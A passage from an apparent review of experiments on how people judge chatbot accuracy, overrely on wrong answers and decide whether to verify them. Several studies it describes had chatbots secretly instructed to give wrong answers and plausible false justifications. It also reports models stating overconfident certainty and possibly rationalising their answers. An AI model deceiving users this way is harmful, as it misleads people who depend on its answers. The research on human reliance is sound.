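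Gillespie and colleagues come closest to connecting doubt with behavior in the same people. They surveyed employees in organizations that use AI and modeled what predicts critical engagement with it. AI literacy was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.41. Trust in AI at work had a coefficient of −0.24, meaning that people who trusted AI more reported examining it less. People who had experienced harm from AI at work, such as extra stress or privacy risks, reported slightly more scrutiny (0.06). Stated doubt and reported scrutiny therefore go together, as they should if doubt affects behavior. However, both came from the same questionnaire. Respondents who want to seem careful can report both low trust and diligent checking, and the two answers will correlate even if those respondents never check a second source.

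## Experiments on how people predict a chatbot's accuracy

People answering a survey have to sum up their own doubt, and most have never worked out a figure. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having each participant predict the chatbot's accuracy on dozens of separate questions. The pattern of predictions reveals the participant's mental model. A participant who puts every question at 80% thinks errors are equally likely on any of them, while one who puts arithmetic at 99% and law at 60% has a theory about where errors fall, even if they couldn't state it.

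Researchers were asking people to predict an AI system's accuracy years before ChatGPT. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people looked at a picture and a question about it, such as how many people it showed, and predicted whether a system named Vicki would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. In some later experiments, people also predict before seeing the answer, which is like deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all. In others, they see the answer and judge whether it is right, which is like deciding whether to believe it.

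### Judging an answer after reading it

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 US adults 40 questions each, along with a chatbot's answers and, in most cases, its explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

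The team also measured the model's internal confidence, which chatbot users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia, the team gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "true". The table compares this internal confidence with people's ratings.

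| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to confidence | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination: model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
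| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: people, wording matched to confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The team computed calibration error by grouping answers with similar ratings and comparing each group's average rating with the share of its answers that were right. If people rate 100 answers at about 95% and 60 are right, that group has a gap of 35 points. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. On the multiple-choice questions, most of people's calibration error came from overconfidence.

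Discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked right answer got a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, so people did only slightly better, at 0.59 or 0.60. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, those scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3, compared with about 1 for the models' internal confidence. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and quoted Steyvers on the "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

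The calibration figures probably overstate how overconfident people are in chatbots. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so hard ones make up an unusually large share. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have seemed 22 points overconfident despite being right about the model's accuracy on the broader sample. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the overconfidence, because people misjudged PaLM 2 the most, and it scored about the same on the full set of exam questions (51%) as on the selected ones (50%).

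In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People gave longer explanations higher ratings but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination at 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. The researchers suspect that training contributes to the problem, since the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer detailed ones. They also conjecture that once a model has produced an answer, it generates whatever explanation makes that answer look likely.

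The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and participants' ratings followed the wording closely. The better scores for matched wording in the table are simulated, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording reliably tracked its confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as a hedged explanation of a low-confidence answer. They also chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all possible cutoffs still gives a calibration error of 20 points and discrimination of 0.65, so the gain does not depend on choosing favorable cutoffs.

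Some of the hedged explanations were also worse. In one question, two carts collided and stuck together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then had the same velocity. When the team asked it to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities. A participant could have doubted that answer because of the bad physics as much as because of the hedge.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. They chose the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the chatbot was right only 39% of the time, so they had some sense of where it was weak, but their own answers were right only 33% of the time. Matched wording improved their ratings but not their answers, because when they doubted the chatbot they didn't know a better answer and couldn't look one up, as they could have outside the laboratory.

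Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were barely better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it than those who rated themselves lower (0.600 against 0.579), and the team found no evidence that the difference was real. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), however, most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar subjects. One relied on tone, saying, "I feel like that was a weird way to say it." The two findings can both hold if knowing a subject helps but people are poor judges of how well they know it. Few people in the experiment had specialist knowledge, so it could not show how well specialists would judge answers in their own field.

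An experiment from the GPT-3.5 period suggests that untrained readers can partly distinguish fabricated text from genuine text. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) had 419 people read genuine text, text with minor fabrications and text with major ones. Readers found the genuine text most truthful, followed by the minor fabrications and then the major ones, and they were most willing to engage with the text in the same order. The experiment also tested a warning, which a later section on interventions covers. The researchers had the fabrications made on purpose, and a model's natural errors may be easier or harder to spot. The minor fabrications are the more relevant comparison today, since current models' wrong answers are often only slightly off.

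### Human projection

The obvious way to predict a chatbot's accuracy before seeing its answer is to consider how hard the question would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, while the adults got 67%. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

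The researchers then paid 911 other people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's results. On average, participants put its chance of success at 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, their estimate fell by about 3 points, when it should not have fallen at all. A separate group predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply. People therefore seem to expect ChatGPT to be better at math than most humans but to struggle with the same sort of problems.

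The same assumption affects how people learn from a single answer. Suppose a father uses a chatbot to check his son's math homework and thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak at math. He believes a strong chatbot solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak one solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. So he initially expects it to solve 89% of easy problems and 45% of hard ones.

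Then the chatbot gets a simple subtraction wrong. A strong mathematician would make this mistake 2% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, so the odds are now 10 to 1 that the chatbot is weak. His forecast for hard problems drops to about 25%. If the chatbot had solved a hard problem, the odds would have been 3.5 to 1 that it was strong, and his forecast for easy problems would have risen to 94%.

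Suppose the chatbot is like ChatGPT in the experiment and gets 82% of problems right, whatever their difficulty. After the silly error, the father stops using it for hard problems, where it would have been right about four times in five. After the impressive success, he expects 6 errors in 100 easy problems and gets 18. In both cases he reasons soundly from the evidence but wrongly assumes that problems that are easy for people are easy for the chatbot.

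Dreyfuss and Raux found this kind of updating when they showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to revise a prediction about a different, difficult problem. They estimated that a success on a very hard problem raised the prediction about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, so at least in this setting, successes on hard problems distorted predictions more than failures on easy ones did.

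More experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people each assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the problems, easy or hard, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the researchers named the AI Morgan and presented it as humanlike, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. When they presented it as a "black box", 15% gave it every problem and 73% found the best policy. In an earlier, larger sample, participants were also less likely to give the black box every problem, but they were no more likely to find the best policy.

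People who overused the AI lost little by doing so. Over 20 problems, half of them easy, the best policy yields 14.4 right answers on average, giving the AI every problem yields 13.2, and never using it yields 10.1. Under these conditions, rejecting the AI because of one silly error would have lost people far more right answers than trusting it with everything.

Strange errors put people off a chatbot more than understandable ones do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Every participant saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. For some, the useless answers were understandable, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. For others, they were stranger, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. Independent raters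 had judged both kinds equally useless. The strange answers reduced participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Of the participants who saw strange answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people who saw strange answers and 15 who saw understandable ones went on to use the chatbot, too few to say much about behavior.

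Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that people have vetted, so the common idea that a chatbot works like a database is roughly right for Dewey. A bizarre reply means that the matching failed, and it is little evidence of the quality of the other answers, most of which users found useful.

### Generalizing from one question to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one kind of question to predict its accuracy on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

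For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. For example, an answer about a television sitcom does not change what people expect of the model's arithmetic. To find pairs that did lead to revisions, the team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their expectations, then used more of the pairs for which it predicted a revision. BERT predicted that people would revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

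People mispredict a model's accuracy when two questions look related to them but the model's results on the two are unrelated. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, correctly tracked which position a soccer player held after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this raised their estimate of its chance of solving a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. It also worked out a quantity in economics but failed a basic arithmetic problem. This kind of inference can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People might use the first only for arithmetic but conclude that the second can do all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from it.

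Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations fit the models' results. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392. The team concluded that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. With such a heavy penalty, the score is close to the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong, which was roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The scoring also removes the effect of how many errors each model makes, so making fewer errors doesn't improve GPT-4's score, and its users could still receive fewer wrong answers than Alpaca's. The expectations came from BERT's predictions, not directly from participants. The result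 does show that people had about as much doubt about a strong model's failures as about a weak one's, and too little in both cases.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also did not fully learn the system's particular strengths and weaknesses.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

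Most of these experiments used GPT-3.5 or models of similar age. A later experiment, reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), used GPT-4o and tested how well people predict its choices rather than its factual accuracy. Participants made economic choices, for example between a safe payment and a risky one, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected GPT-4o to share their own particular preferences. Those with more experience of such systems predicted no better, which counts against the idea that people project their preferences onto chatbots less as they get used to them.

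People's preference for long explanations could easily outlast GPT-3.5, as could their habit of judging how hard a question is for a chatbot by how hard it is for humans. But the 82% accuracy on school mathematics is already out of date, and someone who now expects 80% may be underestimating a current model. Human difficulty is still a poor guide on some material, including the tasks in the Google tests, though not on all of it. The interviewees in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said ChatGPT made errors on highly specific or technical topics, and language models do fabricate very specific facts.

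Asking a newer model how sure it is isn't a dependable way to find its errors. On a visual exam benchmark, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight models overconfident on average, the worst by 59.6 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.1. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while the confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its true accuracy. Across the six developers' models in that test, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst calibration of all the models, even though it was one of the most recent Google models covered. These results concern stated confidence, which can differ from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues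 used.

### A wrong average or a wrong idea of where errors fall

People misjudge which of a chatbot's answers are wrong more consistently than they misjudge its average accuracy. Their average estimate is sometimes badly off and sometimes excellent, depending on the questions. It was far too high for exam questions that PaLM 2 got wrong half the time, but only two points too low for ChatGPT on school mathematics. In both cases, people were poor at picking out the errors. With GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error was nearly as small as the model's own, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than with the older models.

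This mistake can lead people to check the wrong answers even when their average estimate is right. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches four errors in five, and each missed error wastes ten minutes. By the inequality for when to check, checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 12.5%. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT to fail about 10% of the easiest problems and 35% of the hardest. Someone acting on those beliefs would check the hard answers and skip the easy ones, although about 20% of each were wrong. This person would still have appeared almost perfectly calibrated on a survey question about overall accuracy.

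People who rely on general distrust to avoid a chatbot's wrong answers must also reject many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calculates this loss for a model that withholds its least confident answers. If a quarter of the model's answers are wrong and its confidence has a discrimination of 0.71, it must discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Readers judging by what seemed doubtful, with a discrimination of 0.6, would have to reject even more right answers to reach the same error rate.

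## Experiments on whether people follow wrong answers

A person who thinks a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right will probably still use its answer if they have no better idea, as most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did. To study how people decide whether to use an answer, experimenters make a chatbot give wrong answers and count how often participants submit them as their own. Some experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the chatbot, so that they can compare each person's doubts with their behavior, but they nearly always ask after the task.

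### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first.

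In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone and gave the other 238 an optional chat window with each puzzle. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. For each puzzle, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. It responded as usual on any other subject. Participants then typed in their own answer.

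People with the chat window opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chat window solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Those two figures include the puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

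These follow rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62, which means participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But they had such a strong bias toward accepting answers (−1.14) that they still followed four in five wrong ones.

Having a chatbot also made people more confident. Those with the chat window rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points higher than those who worked alone. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since they solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. But participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

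Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. Across their three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading. In the other 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer.

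Both labels describe how a person was thinking, but the researchers classified people by their final answers. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes, arrived at ten cents and opened the chat to check would count as having surrendered.

### How much of this the chatbot caused

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many participants who answered ten cents after the chatbot did would have given that answer anyway.

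Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot had a wrong answer. If an unopened chat window had no effect, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. That assumption is plausible, since participants in Study 2 who rarely or never used the chat did about as well as people without one. Participants followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw. By this estimate, about 27 of those 80 replaced a right answer they would have found alone, and in most of the other 53 cases they would have been wrong without the chatbot.

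By the same method, seeing a right answer raised accuracy by about 46 points. Access to the chatbot therefore helped on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. If people opened the chat and followed it at the same rates, access would make them worse off only if the chatbot were wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. With a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system with better judgment can be sensible. Participants in Study 1 had no feedback showing that this chatbot was much less reliable than the ones they used at home.

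The follow rates also leave out people who kept the chat closed. Participants opened the chat and followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all puzzles for which the chatbot had one ready. Ignoring the chatbot is another way to act on doubt. In Study 2, the 170 of 485 participants who used the chat once or never had an average trust score of 3.45, compared with 4.44 among the others. A follow rate calculated only from opened chats therefore comes mostly from the more trusting participants.

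### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, which recruited 450 people online, some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table adds sensitivity and bias, calculated from the published follow rates.

| Shaw and Nave's experiments | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias |
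|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Participants who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so their sensitivity was about zero. The difference between the two groups in Study 2 could be due to chance, so this result does not prove that hurry makes people less selective. The same result would also appear if people under time pressure fell back on the tempting answer, whether or not a chatbot suggested it.

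The bonus and feedback had a much clearer effect. Participants who received them rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that received neither, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Most of the change was in sensitivity, which roughly quadrupled.

Participants became more discerning mainly by getting better at the puzzles. Every participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot. The group with the bonus and feedback solved it 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the other group. The 21.8-point difference is almost the same size as the increase in rejected answers. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents can reject an answer of ten cents, whatever they think of chatbots.

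There is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from the chatbot's wrong answers. In the group with the bonus and feedback, accuracy was 18.7 points lower on puzzles with a wrong answer available than on the puzzle without a chatbot. In the other group it was 11.7 points lower. The difference between these losses is within the range of chance. People who try harder solve more puzzles alone, so they have more right answers to give up for the chatbot's wrong ones.

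Study 3 doesn't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, since the same participants got both. From the feedback, participants would have learned that the chatbot had misled them, which people rarely find out in daily life. Without the money, a wrong answer had no consequences for participants, so by the inequality for when checking is worthwhile, they had little reason to make an effort.

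### Stated trust and following errors

Shaw and Nave asked participants three questions about their trust in AI, and people who reported more trust followed more wrong answers. In Study 1, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47 (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). For a person with an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, one standard deviation more trust would raise the chance to about 93%, and one less would lower it to about 54%. What people say about AI is therefore connected to what they do with its answers, but by this estimate, someone with clearly below-average trust would still follow a wrong answer about half the time.

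People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and test scores predicted this more strongly than trust did. The odds of following a wrong answer fell by a factor of more than four for each standard deviation increase in score. That makes sense for puzzles, where the surest way to reject a wrong answer is to find the right one.

Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so it is uncertain whether trust made them more likely to follow wrong answers or noticing wrong answers lowered their trust. Those who missed every mistake had no such reason to trust the chatbot less, so people who followed wrong answers would have reported more trust even if trust had no influence on behavior. Measuring trust before the task would rule this out, but it could make participants more wary.

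An experiment in January 2024 measured trust after each answer, which avoids part of the problem. The researchers asked 199 US residents three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an encyclopedia of an imaginary world. Each question came with a recommendation from an unspecified "AI-assistant". Half of the participants saw recommendations written by ChatGPT, and the other half saw text from the short extracts that Google displayed above its search results. Some recommendations were wrong. Participants could follow the recommendation, go against it or decline to answer. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7 before learning whether the recommendation was right.

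Participants reported less trust after learning that a recommendation was wrong. Average trust fell from 5.01 on the first question to 4.43 on the third, then to 3.46 once they learned that the third recommendation was wrong. On the third question, those whose second recommendation had been wrong reported less trust (4.20) than those whose second had been right (4.66). Neither overall trust nor reliance differed significantly between ChatGPT's text and Google's extracts on these three questions. However, participants didn't know that a chatbot had written the ChatGPT text, and they couldn't ask it anything.

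In this experiment, the researchers measured doubt and reliance in the same people, close together in time, so they could have checked whether those who reported less trust in a recommendation were the ones who rejected it. They did not report that comparison. They had planned to examine trust only as an explanation for a difference in reliance between the two sources, and they found no such difference.

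Such a comparison needs care because of how the same experiment paid participants. A right answer earned five cents, a wrong one cost five cents, and declining to answer left the bonus unchanged. A participant who thought a recommendation had a 70% chance of being right would expect to gain two cents on average by following it, and so could honestly report substantial doubt and still be right to follow it.

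### Errors in shopping and medical advice

Planting errors in half of the answers gives researchers plenty of data but makes the chatbot unrealistically inaccurate. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, mostly relied on errors the model made on its own. In the spring of 2023, they asked people to choose delivery vehicles for an imaginary business. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. One group used a conventional search engine, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

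The last pair of cars was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with them folded down. This made the 4Runner seem to have less cargo space than the other car, when it had more. As was typical of chatbot errors in that period, the wrong number looked reasonable.

People with the GPT-3.5 tool, which answered in prose, finished faster than people with a conventional search engine, used fewer but more complex queries, and found the experience more satisfying. They chose about as accurately when the model's information was right, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much and chose worse. The search engine listed separate sources that might disagree, so its users had a chance of noticing a problem without already suspecting one, while users of the GPT-3.5 tool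 would have had to become suspicious first.

Spatharioti and colleagues also surveyed participants about the tool after the last task. This gave them some measure of both doubt and reliance for the same people, but they used the ratings to compare the two tools. An overall reliability rating can't show whether a person doubted the 4Runner figure when choosing. Blanchard and colleagues point out that participants reported being more satisfied with their experience of the tool even when their decisions were less accurate, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for a measure of doubt.

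*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) found a different kind of failure with medical questions. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them which condition the person in the scenario might have and what to do about it, such as whether to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

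Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, people using the models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Following the models too closely can't explain the gap on conditions, because participants who gave the models all the details and copied the answers would have identified nearly every condition.

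A Nature Asia (2026) press release about the study says the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. A chatbot's accuracy on a complete question is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for someone who forgets to mention a stiff neck. A user could know a model's test score exactly and still expect too much from their own conversations with it, which complicates the idea of calibration.

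Blanchard and colleagues classify Bean and colleagues' experiment as measuring reliance, but not skepticism or verification. A participant who got a correct suggestion and distrusted it would have given the same final answer as one who never got the suggestion. The results are therefore good evidence that access to an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but weak evidence about whether participants doubted its suggestions.

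### Hesitating and then accepting

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people recruited from two universities, because final answers show little about how people reached them. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a 700-word scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen.

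Hidden instructions made the chatbot give wrong information in every task. It defended a false ranking of the survival items, added 11 small distortions to the article and gave 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of these errors that remained in a participant's final work. For the survival items, they compared the rankings each person made with and without the chatbot.

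They cut the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups that came mainly from people who had kept many of the errors or mainly from people who had kept few. In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the article and trip tasks, the pattern of reading the task page carefully at the start never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.

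In one of the patterns Liu and colleagues describe, users with high overreliance hesitated at first and then trusted and adopted the chatbot's answer. This seems to show a gap between doubt and behavior, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a cluster of nine people in the survival task, who stopped moving the mouse and typing for a while on the task page and then typed and deleted text in the chat window. The researchers interpreted the pause as hesitation, but these people could equally have been reading slowly or thinking about how to word a question. Since the pause came before the typing, some of them may not yet have seen the answer they were supposedly doubting.

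A participant's own account is more convincing evidence that people can question an answer and still accept it. One user with high overreliance described asking the chatbot for a ranking and then "discuss[ing] with her about some controversial points" before submitting the list. This user acted on a doubt, but the chatbot was certain to reassure them because the researchers had instructed it to give plausible false reasons when anyone asked for an explanation. By contrast, one participant with low overreliance asked the chatbot what conditions on the moon were like and then ranked the items without its list.

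Participants probably relied on the chatbot more than they would have at home. The researchers told them to use it, warned that they might be paid less if they did not take the experiment seriously, and set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without help. After the tasks, all the participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the chatbot, so the study measured stated trust and overreliance in the same people. But because they answered afterwards, we can't tell from the questionnaire what they doubted when they pasted a false admission price.

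### When people can also search the web

In most of these experiments, people had no convenient way to look up an answer or were told not to, so the experiments are a poor test of whether people check what a chatbot tells them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) put a web search button under the chatbot and let people visit any site, including other chatbots. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six. Its answer appeared automatically, so the results do not depend on who chose to open it. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

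Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited at least one ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for every one of the six questions, 63 never visited one, and 54 did so for only some questions. In their written comments, however, 115 participants said they check under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounds wrong. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since someone could check selectively using other AI tools, or could find all six questions doubtful. Still, they suggest that people check more out of habit, and less in response to the particular answer, than they think.

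Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no measurable difference to how often people checked an ordinary website. If they had been reacting to signs of error, they should have checked the wrong answers more often. The wrong answers were plausible, and people evidently saw few signs of error in them.

These results don't show that people ignore whether checking is worth their time. Each of the six questions carried the same £0.10 bonus for a right answer, which is worth about 29 seconds of a participant's time at the basic pay of £12.50 an hour. If the answer had an even chance of being wrong, a perfect check would have been worth about 14 seconds. By that standard, the 63 people who never visited a website acted sensibly, and the 82 who always did were more careful than the money justified. An experimenter would have to vary the stakes to test whether doubt leads people to check when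 the answer matters.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants were anchored to the chatbot's answer and settled for one source that agreed with it. The choice of questions may also explain the result. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. On the biodiversity question, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia list also ranks Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. A participant who checked could easily have found a source that seemed to confirm the error. In terms of the inequality, the chance of a check catching the error was low.

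People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way to check answers. Their further analysis gives this advice little support. Participants who generally used more AI tools did better than those who used fewer, but individual participants did no better on questions where they used more tools than usual. People who consult several AI tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

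Trust was again related to behavior. Participants with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit an ordinary website. One standard deviation more trust doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer and raised the odds of accepting a right one by about 70%. These effects offset each other, and trust had no clear relation to accuracy over all six questions. Stated trust in this experiment seems to reflect a general readiness to accept answers, which is called bias in signal detection theory. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored higher on familiarity with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" found the right answer more often, but they were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot or significantly more likely to check.

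A friendly manner also affected agreement. About half of the participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect on wrong answers in particular, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Friendliness may make people more likely to accept any answer, whether it is right or wrong.

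Two of the researchers' choices probably made the participants look more careful than the public. First, they required people to install a tracking extension. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned this, and those who stayed knew that the researchers could see which sites they visited. Second, the researchers removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. They meant to exclude careless participants, but they could also have removed people who accept everything a chatbot tells them.

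Like Shaw and Nave, Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only at the end, although they treat it as an attitude people had from the start. Someone who searched the web and found results that contradicted the chatbot would have had reason to rate it lower. The average trust rating was 3.43 out of 7, which is slightly distrustful. It's impossible to tell how much of that distrust people started with and how much came from seeing a chatbot be wrong half the time.

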